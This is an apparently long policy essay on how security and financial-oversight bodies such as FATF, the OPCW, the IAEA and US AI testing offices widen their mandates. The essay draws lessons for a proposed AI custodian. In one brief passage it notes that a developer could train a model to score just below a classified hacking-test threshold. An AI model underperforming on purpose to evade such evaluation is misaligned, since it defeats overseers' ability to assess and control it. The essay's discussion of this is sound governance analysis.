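The need for a permanent task force was much less obvious in 1989, when it might have written its standards, seen countries adopt them and closed. Its later work on terrorism and weapons programmes had no foreseeable end, and helped to remove the deadline that might have limited these new tasks. Members also never had to decide whether the original work against drug money had been successful enough to justify keeping the task force.

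Orrick's *FATF releases permanent mandate to combat money laundering and other proliferation financing* (2019) lists what the new mandate covers, including a duty to respond to "significant new and emerging threats" to the financial system. This duty works like a catch-all clause, although members still have to agree on each new standard. Ministers did tighten their supervision of the FATF at the same time, choosing to meet every two years instead of every four, as the speech had proposed.

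### Fifty years of American law

American law came earlier and was broader. When Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, legislators were worried about Americans hiding money in secret foreign accounts, and the act's reports were meant for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations from the beginning. Using bank reports against tax evaders was therefore mission creep for FATF, at most, and not for the Treasury. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, 66.3 per cent of the investigations in which its criminal investigators use the reports are tax cases, and only 2.5 per cent involve narcotics.

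Four later laws built on the act. In 1986, Congress made money laundering a federal crime as part of an anti-drug package, but the list of predicate crimes already went well beyond drugs. It also banned "structuring", or splitting a deposit to stay below the reporting threshold. A 1992 law followed the collapse of BCCI, an international bank that had laundered drug money. It let the Treasury require reports of suspicious activity and protected banks from lawsuits by the customers they reported. The Patriot Act of 2001 added terrorism, required many more kinds of business to run anti-laundering programmes, and opened the reports to intelligence agencies. The 2020 law, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto as part of a defence bill, confirmed that the rules cover virtual currencies and added dealers in antiquities. It also required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owns them.

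Each of these expansions was made by law, with a recorded vote. The reports have also been put to new uses without a vote, because American banks must report any suspected illegal activity, including kinds Congress did not have in mind. FinCEN guides the banks by publishing notices about what to look for. In the 2025 fiscal year, the subjects included sexual extortion, deepfake fraud and Iranian oil smuggling.

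One recent use of anti-money-laundering rules is against people smuggling. A FinCEN analysis in August 2026 linked nearly $5 billion of suspicious activity to it. Orrick (2026) reports that suspicious activity filings about smuggling peaked at 29,266 in 2024 and fell by 62 per cent the next year, as illegal crossings of the southern US border also fell. Money-transfer shops made about 97 per cent of the filings. In 59 per cent of their reports, the shops listed the lack of a verifiable relationship between sender and recipient as one reason for suspicion, so clerks now have some reason to question how a customer knows the person receiving the money.

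In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to designate drug cartels as terrorist organisations. FinCEN then started a series of meetings with banks and police to support the order, with fentanyl as a main subject. Governments had built the anti-money-laundering system for drug money and later extended it to cover terrorists. Classing drug traffickers as terrorists let officials use the powers added for terrorism against the drug trade.

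### A threshold that inflation lowered

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since the early 1970s. If it had kept up with inflation, it would now be nearly $87,000. Consumer prices rose by a factor of about 3.93 between 1970 and 1995. Gayed (2026), in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*, calculates that $3,000 now buys what $1,359 bought in 1995, a further factor of 2.21, for a total of about 8.67.

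| Year | Threshold needed to match $10,000 in 1970 | What $10,000 was worth in 1970 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1986 | $28,200 | $3,540 |
| 1992 | $36,200 | $2,770 |
| 2001 | $45,600 | $2,190 |
| 2020 | $66,700 | $1,500 |
| 2026 | $86,700 | $1,150 |

A grocer who deposited $1,200 in cash in 1970 was far below the reporting threshold. Adjusted for inflation, the same deposit is about $10,400 today, and the bank must report it unless it has exempted the business. Congress passed a major law in each of the middle four years of the table but did not change the threshold in any of them. Inflation therefore extended reporting to smaller payments without anyone having to argue for it. The real increase in reporting is smaller than the table suggests because people use less cash than they did, and cash reports have risen only modestly in recent years, from 20.6 million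 in 2022 to 21.5 million in 2025.

Inflation also weakened a legal safeguard. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, but Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. The reporting threshold was then worth about $68,000 in today's money. Over fifty years inflation cut its real value by 85 per cent, without any new rule to challenge. If the Treasury had made the same cut in one step, somebody would surely have sued.

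As prices rise, a reporting threshold fixed in money covers more transactions. A computing threshold for AI covers fewer capable systems as algorithms improve, because the same capability then takes less computing. A threshold in a custodian's mandate would need a review date in either case.

### Why adding a crime is cheap

Suppose a reporting system costs 100 to build, plus 2 for each crime it covers. A government that builds it to catch drug money must believe that doing so is worth at least 102. A later government that wants to add illegal logging need only believe that the addition is worth at least 2. If banks pay nine-tenths of the 2, the government pays only 0.2 and can justify adding almost any crime.

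On these numbers, the second crime is far easier to add than the first, but the tenth is no easier than the second. That fits FATF's history better than the idea that each addition makes the next one easier. The most important decision is whether to build the system, because building it makes every later addition easier.

Private firms bear most of the cost. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN credits its recent deregulation with $10 billion in savings. FinCEN has reason to overstate its achievements, but even a tenth of that would be several times its annual budget of roughly $190 million. Customers also face fees, delays and closed accounts, though few of them could say how much of this is due to any particular crime on the list.

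Political incentives favor adding crimes to the list as strongly as budgetary ones do. A minister who opposes adding illegal logging seems to side with the loggers. It is hard to argue that the list is already long enough to leave out any particular crime, since each does real harm and covering one more costs little.

An AI custodian could create the same conditions. If it required developers to scan users' conversations for attempts to design a pathogen and report what they found, the developers would build filters, hire reviewers and set up a channel to the government. Adding fraud or child abuse to the filter would then take little extra work, and few people would want to argue against it. A custodian that tested models but received no reports about users would leave later legislators much less to extend to other crimes.

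### Results, and the argument from displacement

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, gave the harshest estimate of what these rules achieve in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He calculated that authorities recover about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent, and that firms spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover. The percentage is rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn. But if they earned only a third of Pol's figure, authorities would still be recovering just 0.3 per cent. A better objection is that the amount recovered doesn't account for crimes that people never committed because they couldn't have spent the profits.

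In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter examined how the official evaluators measure success. They found that neither FATF nor the International Monetary Fund had seriously tried to weigh the system's costs against its benefits, and that the evaluations were carried out as if the system had no harmful side effects. By then FATF had begun to grade countries on effectiveness as well as on their laws. In 2019 it reported that half of the countries assessed had a low or moderate understanding of their risks, and that two-thirds were not prosecuting terrorist finance effectively. It responded by promising more guidance and follow-up, much as the Fund's economists had responded to failed loan programmes.

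Investigators nevertheless find the reports useful. According to FinCEN's review, 11.7 per cent of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in 2025 began with one. The review also found that 88.6 per cent of new cases had a report on the main subject, but this is weaker evidence, because a case can have a report on file without depending on it. Two-thirds of those subjects had a cash report, and anyone who handles a lot of banknotes will have one.

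According to FBI figures in the same review, reports were linked to 47.6 per cent of active investigations in the bureau's organised drug crime programme but only 15.1 per cent in international terrorism, the lowest share of the five programmes listed. The system still seems to work best for something close to its original purpose, although a single report about a terrorist could be worth more than many about drug dealers.

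Defenders of the additions argue that criminals move to whatever the rules don't cover. If banks check their customers, launderers will use casinos, lawyers, estate agents or bitcoin, and if one country is strict, they will go to another. FATF's history calls the financial system "only as strong as its weakest link". This is a strong argument for covering more kinds of business and more countries, and it justifies the virtual asset rules fairly well. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, for instance, hackers locked people's computers and collected over $140,000 in bitcoin.

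Evasion does little to justify adding crimes, because a drug dealer doesn't escape the rules by becoming a tax evader. The exception is a launderer who avoids conviction by claiming that the money came from an offence the rules don't cover, such as cigarette smuggling, a defence that FATF dealt with in 1996. Otherwise, as with export controls, evasion doesn't explain why the rules' purposes grew.

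### What the United States has cut back

*FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the largest reversal, which concerns the company ownership reports that Congress required in the 2020 law. FinCEN's rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Business owners and others challenged it, and courts blocked it for a time. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies and then exempted all of them, which left the rule covering about 20,000 foreign companies.

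A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announced that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. The exemption could still be reversed, because the Treasury issued the rule under a power to make exemptions and Congress has not repealed the law. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) warns that this is not necessarily the end of reporting for American companies. But deletion would make a return slower, because a later administration would have to collect the data from millions of owners again.

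FinCEN has been cutting back elsewhere too. In April 2026 it proposed new rules for banks' anti-laundering programmes, which FinCEN (2026) said would focus the programmes on the most useful information about the most serious threats. The proposal would lighten the banks' work but strengthen the agency, because it affirms FinCEN's central role in supervision and would have banking regulators consult it before taking significant action. Pape's *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (2026) reports that in October FinCEN dropped planned rules on privately held cryptocurrency and on mixers, which are services that hide where coins came from. In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border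 Transfer Proposal* (2026).

Later that month FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks and brokers to verify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, puts the number of such openings at about 5.46 million a year.

The cash threshold has not changed, although some in both parties support raising it. A House bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the committee approved the bill by only 30 votes to 24. It reached the full House in March 2026, and its supporters later tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*. Rep. Loudermilk's office claims in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold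 Modernization Act* (2026) that the bill would reduce the burden on banks by 60 to 80 per cent. Because $30,000 today is worth about what $10,000 was worth in 1986, the bill would offset inflation only since then. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute has urged the Treasury to use inflation as the benchmark for every reporting threshold.

In July, FinCEN's director told legislators that the Treasury might act on the thresholds itself, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). In September, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department was working on increases and might consider how long a bank had known a customer, PYMNTS reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). By early December the general threshold was still $10,000.

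Since 2025, FinCEN has issued temporary orders that cut the threshold for reporting cash transactions from $10,000 to $1,000 for money-transfer shops and similar businesses in places near the Mexican border. The new threshold is about $115 in 1970 dollars. PolicyRisk's *Southwest Border Money Shops Face New Cash-Tracking Rules* describes an order that ran from September 2025 to March 2026. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reports another in September 2026 for parts of Texas and New Mexico.

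The same administration ordered both changes, so general hostility to regulation can't explain them. The owners of 32 million companies have trade associations, lawyers and access to legislators. People who send cash to relatives from a shop in El Paso have much less influence, and the order that affects them is aimed at cartels. None of the narrowing has removed a crime from the list. Officials have narrowed the rules on who must report, how often and about what sums, because those rules burden people who can complain. No similar group pushes to remove a predicate crime, so governments have little reason to reconsider one after adding it.

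## Security bodies that stayed narrow, shrank or closed

The CIA's covert action, the Entity List and FATF attract historians, lawyers and campaigners largely because they grew. Few people write books about an agency that inspects the same things for forty years. Suppose that 100 agencies start with narrow mandates and 20 outgrow them. If researchers write about 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, a reader will find that 15 of the 19 agencies covered outgrew their mandates, and conclude that nearly four-fifths of all agencies do, when the true share is one-fifth.

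One way to correct this selection bias is to count every agency founded in a given period, whether or not anyone found it interesting. Political scientists have done this to measure how long American agencies last, but nobody seems to have done it to measure how far their mandates spread, which would be much harder.

### How often agencies close

Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count of agency closures in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15 per cent) had gone by 1973. But Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, note that Kaufman himself called his selection biased "heavily in favor of continuity", since many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state. His comparison also missed every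 agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided that gap by following agencies from birth. He listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's own manual, which has an appendix of terminated agencies. Of these, 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but the correct figure is 59 per cent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so an agency's average chance of ending in any given year was a little under 4 per cent. The risk rose when an agency's political opponents took power. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, for example, they closed the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months.

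An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age and legal form. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts. Boin and colleagues followed 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those that Congress created by law had lasted 37 years on average, while those created by executive or departmental order, of which there were only eight, had lasted 8.5 years. If a president set up an AI custodian by order, a successor could probably close it easily.

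### Survival and scope

These studies undermine Downs's claim that agencies rarely die, but they don't show that mandates stay narrow. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it loses its name, place and function, even though, as he notes, its staff and part of its work usually move elsewhere.

The On-Site Inspection Agency closed even though its mandate had widened. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, the United States created it in 1988 to carry out inspections under one missile treaty with the Soviet Union. It later took on inspections for the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, and in 1998 the government merged it into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Boin and colleagues would count the merger as a termination, but a study of mandates would record an expansion from one treaty to several, followed by absorption into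 a broader agency.

Security agencies' roles sometimes shrink. The Selective Service System, which drafted Americans for the Vietnam War, lost most of its work when the armed forces switched to volunteers in 1973, but it still exists. Finding out whether a mandate stayed narrow requires comparing, for each agency, what it was allowed to do at different dates.

### Chemical weapons: a broad ban and a short list

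The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and has 193 member states. The convention's ban extends beyond any fixed list of chemicals. Under its general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine held to treat water is therefore legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone loads it into a barrel bomb.

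The convention also has three schedules, which list certain chemicals for inspectors to check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

| Schedule | Peaceful use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, which goes into some inks and can make mustard gas |
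| 3 | May be made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics |

Chlorine is not on any of the lists. The OPCW also inspects plants that make organic chemicals not on the lists, and these plants account for most of its routine visits to industry.

Like a good catch-all clause, this design fixes the purpose without limiting the items it covers. A newly invented poison still falls under the ban, and inspectors have only limited powers over a company that makes paint. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the schedules passes if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the full membership decides. Members first changed the schedules in 2019, when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents after the poisonings in Salisbury, England. Amending the convention itself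 is much harder, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it.

### The power to name attackers

In Syria, the OPCW's investigators could at first establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. From 2015, a joint body with the United Nations identified those responsible. According to The Trench, a specialist site on chemical and biological weapons, Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, after the body had blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW's members, where Russia has no veto. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reports in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* that more than 64 countries backed the request for a special session.

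On 27 June 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to adopt a British-led decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*. The decision required OPCW staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It also allowed the director-general to help any member investigating a chemical attack on its own territory to identify the perpetrators.

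McLeish sets out the objections in *Chemical weapons*. Russia argued that only the Security Council could blame a state, and Iran argued that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to do so. Opponents wanted the question to go to an amendment conference, where it would certainly have failed, because 24 states were against it and the 82 in favour were short of a majority of the 193 members. Supporters relied on articles that let the members decide questions within the convention's scope and promote its "object and purpose". They also relied on the convention's annex on inspections, which already requires investigators of an alleged attack to report anything that might reveal the origin of the weapon. The 2018 decision uses the same word, "origin".

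The change looks more like fulfilment of the original purpose, through interpretation, than mission creep. The convention had always addressed this danger, and the OPCW gained the power to name attackers but not to punish them. The change also fails Koops's test for creep, because the members knew exactly what they were changing and argued about it in detail. Russia and Iran still had a fair complaint about procedure. They had joined a treaty that nobody could amend over their objection, then found that a two-thirds majority could decide what counted as an amendment.

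The losing side then tried to block the new work through the budget. The Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a draft budget that paid for the work, but the draft needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the council's 41 members. Reuters (2018) reported that the full membership then had to vote on a budget for the first time, and passed it by 99 to 27.

The United States supported the 2018 decision but has since done more damage to the OPCW's finances than the decision's opponents did. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual funding, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, which is part of its original purpose. Withholding money can keep an agency small, but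 the cuts can affect its original work as well as its newer tasks.

### Nuclear inspectors before and after Iraq

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The nearest precedent for an AI custodian in that history is the international authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, which was never created. The United States put the plan to the United Nations in 1946, and it would have given the authority a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, by one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

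The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, got much less. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and runs checks, known as safeguards, that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and only where a state had agreed to them, often because a supplier insisted. Later rules in the 1960s added larger reactors and fuel plants. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, treaty members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But West Germany and Japan, whose industries worried about commercial secrets, had pressed for limits on the inspections, and in practice inspectors mostly checked what governments declared.

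Iraq exploited this. Inspectors regularly visited its declared site at Tuwaitha and accounted for the fuel there. After the Gulf War of 1991, teams given special powers by the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

The IAEA then sorted the possible remedies by whether it already had the legal authority to use them. Its lawyers thought existing agreements allowed some, such as taking dust samples at places inspectors could visit, and the agency went ahead with those. The remedies that needed new authority went into the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and certain research, and must let inspectors into undeclared places at short notice, often 24 hours.

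The board couldn't impose these duties, because each state's safeguards agreement is a treaty, which binds only those who consent to it. More than 140 states have since brought a protocol into force. Iran signed one in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped again in 2021. The agency had also needed outside help to find Iran's secret work, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

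The IAEA's statute doesn't mention nuclear security, which means protecting material from thieves and terrorists, a different danger from governments building bombs. The agency had offered guidance on it since the 1970s. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the board approved a much larger programme, with a fund for voluntary contributions. The IAEA now trains border guards, helps hospitals secure radioactive sources and advises the hosts of big sporting events.

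Strengthening the agency's powers against the danger it was founded to watch took six years, and states then had to ratify the change one by one. Its expansion into a second danger took six months. The most likely reason is that the Additional Protocol burdens the states that accept it, whereas the security programme offers them help they can refuse. Requiring members' consent seems to be effective at limiting new powers over them, but does little to limit new services for them. An international AI custodian might find it very hard to gain access to another data centre and very easy to start advising governments on fraud.

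### Two bodies that ended

From 1949, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to coordinate their export controls, which kept arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial equipment from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, China. CoCom had no founding treaty and had 17 members by the end. Any member could block a change to the lists of controlled goods or another member's request for an exception. Members expanded the lists during the Korean War, cut them in the 1950s as European governments sought more trade, and tightened them again in the 1980s.

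CoCom's members closed it in March 1994. Its purpose was tied to particular adversaries, and disappeared once Russia was a prospective partner. FATF's members could say that crime was an enduring concern, and an AI custodian's supporters could say the same of dangerous AI, so neither FATF nor a custodian has such an obvious point at which to stop.

After CoCom closed, its members kept their national control lists, and in 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement began coordinating them. Russia was a member, and no country could veto another's sale. CoCom's focus on the Soviet bloc also had a drawback. Its list cuts of July 1990 made sense for a group worried about Moscow, but they nearly let Iraq have its furnaces.

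The US Atomic Energy Commission is the closest thing to an AI custodian that American law has produced. In 1946 Congress gave this civilian body a near-monopoly over nuclear materials, the plants that made them, weapons development and the related information. Congress ended the monopoly in 1954 by letting private companies build reactors, and told the commission to both promote and license the new industry. The commission's laboratories also worked on biology, medicine and a plan to dig harbours with nuclear explosions.

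By the early 1970s critics were accusing the Atomic Energy Commission of playing down reactor safety to help the industry it was promoting. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept fairly closely to them. Everything else, including weapons work, went to a new energy research agency, where the mandate widened to include coal and solar power. The Department of Energy took over that agency's work three years later.

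This dispute is relevant to current proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international AI agency with a mandate both to spread the benefits of AI and to develop safeguards. Sharing benefits attracts members, as Wasil and colleagues point out, but it also gives the agency a reason to take on more work and clients who want it to.

### Five features compared

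| | OPCW | IAEA | CoCom | Atomic Energy Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may amend the mandate | All members, through a treaty amendment | Two-thirds of members, but each state must accept new inspection duties | All members, informally | Congress, by ordinary law |
| Member vetoes | Over amendments, but not over interpretation | Over a state's own new duties | Over lists and exceptions | None |
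| Control of money | Members' dues | Members' dues and voluntary funds | Members, who paid for a small secretariat | Congress |
| Organised industry able to object | Chemical companies | Nuclear companies, through their governments | Exporters | Nuclear companies, though many wanted its help |
| Reusable data | Company declarations, under strict confidentiality | Safeguards records, also confidential | Little beyond licence requests | Weapons designs and decades of secret research |

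The Atomic Energy Commission widened furthest. One legislature could add to its work by ordinary vote, no member could block the addition, and its laboratories and knowledge were useful for many things. Where members held vetoes, new burdens on them came slowly or not at all. Industry probably also helped keep mandates narrow. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the convention has an annex to protect confidential information, including that of businesses. The annex makes the OPCW's files hard to use for anything else. Objections from those affected also helped end the bulk collection of American telephone records and most company-ownership reporting.

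But four cases prove very little. Even if each of the five features is simply present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and four bodies can cover at most four. The commission was also the only national body here, so its growth might have come from that alone, or from the appeal of nuclear power in the 1950s. Anyone who picks these cases also already knows how they turned out, which is another form of the same selection bias. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and warns that six can suggest patterns but can't establish causes.

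A narrow body may also be ineffective. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate whose mandate could widen, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors revealed the work. Wasil and colleagues add that the United States rejected a proposed verification system because of concern about proprietary information. Objections of this sort can also limit what an inspectorate does. A custodian with the IAEA's rules of consent would face the same trade-off, because a government with a secret AI project could decline the protocol that would let inspectors look for it.

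## What has happened to the AI oversight bodies created since 2023

The offices that governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI are the existing bodies most similar to an AI custodian. Unlike the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, they have no treaties, legal rights of entry or decades of records. The American office has had three names in three years. So far its history looks more like an office losing its work to more powerful ones than like mission creep.

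### One American office, three names

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops technical standards. President Joe Biden had just signed an order that gave NIST much of the government's work on AI. The institute was to write guidelines for developers, work out how to test the most advanced models, and test some itself. It had no statute of its own and no power to compel companies. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024.

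Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results, and other leading developers had not signed any.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute survived, and that June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. The centre kept its voluntary tests, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden back doors, and to help protect American companies from burdensome regulation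 abroad, which is a matter of trade policy rather than model safety.

The centre's third name came mostly from a change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Within two weeks the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NASA also changed its wording, even in an explainer first published two years earlier, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024).

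The budget hardly changed during all this. Congress again provided up to $10 million for 2026, and Rasser estimates a total of about $30 million since 2024, an average of about $10 million a year over the three years.

### Britain's institute

Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force that ministers had given £100 million. Its stated mission was to keep the country from being surprised by rapid advances in AI, a much looser purpose than guarding against a named danger. Like its American counterpart, it has no basis in statute and depends on developers to let it test their models.

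In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks, on chemical and biological weapons, and on AI that escapes human control. It also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI for crimes such as fraud and making images of child sexual abuse.

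Kyle said at the time that the institute's work would not change. The new team on ordinary crime seems inconsistent with that, though the institute's first plans were already broad enough to cover AI's effects on society. As with the crimes on FATF's list, the addition took few new resources, because the institute already had the engineers and the access. But the institute only studies these crimes, and has no powers over the people who commit them or the companies whose models they use.

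Britain has also spent much more. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million. The two bodies began in the same month with similar tasks and equally little legal authority, but they have fared very differently. This is probably because their governments wanted different things from them, since the staff at both had much the same reasons to want more money.

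### The order of June 2026

Testing had been voluntary from the start, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 kept it voluntary but changed who would run it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a scheme.

Officials would first build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would then decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help officials choose those partners. NIST's only role in this part of the order is to be consulted on the design. The NSA's director does not have to consult it about designating a model, and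 the order does not mention the centre.

The scheme is also narrower than the centre's own work, because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift here from safety, such as whether a system's aims match human values, towards security against outside threats. It also points out that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find a problem, and that the order came with no new money.

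Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of AI models. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Fable and Mythos. The disclaimer, though accurate, protected companies less than they might have supposed. Companies may also find it harder to refuse a voluntary review when the same government has recently shut down a competitor's best product.

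The order widened the NSA's mandate by law. The agency, which intercepts messages and protects secret networks, would now also judge which commercial products were dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The article suggests that research centres which take no money from developers should check the assessments, and that NIST should publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. A public test of hacking ability could tell attackers which methods work, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, so there is a case for classifying the tests. These reasons don't justify keeping secret how the government picks the companies that get early access.

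Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, calls the administration's new stance "custodial". The word describes the administration's attitude better than its legal authority, because the order did not give officials custody of any model and developers could ignore it without breaking any rule.

### A centre that stopped publishing

About a week after the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Some of the centre's work has still become public. In October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI, a private company, had published a test of AI risks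 in chemistry through a partnership with the centre.

The centre was also losing its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

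Critics told ABC News that politicians might alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, since an office can gain money and lose its independence at the same time. An informal arrangement makes the critics' worry harder to check, because there is no order or budget line to examine.

Lutnick himself seems to have invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre in about April, according to the report that Reuters cites. The autonomy-minded executive Wilson describes would have resisted sharing control. But the centre is a tiny part of Lutnick's department, and he may have been glad to share the blame if a test went wrong. There is no record of what the centre's own staff wanted.

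The testing scheme is secret. The White House finished it in August but still had not released the text when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The plaintiff, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, reached an agreement with the government that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents.

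This secrecy makes mission creep harder for outsiders to identify. In Somalia, people could compare what the troops were doing with a published resolution. If the government widens the testing scheme next year, say from hacking to political bias, outsiders will have no original text to compare it with.

### Promises that acquired dates

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops AI through xAI. By Mascellino's account, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking that nobody had asked for. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent board committee would oversee them all. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and left open turning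 it into law later.

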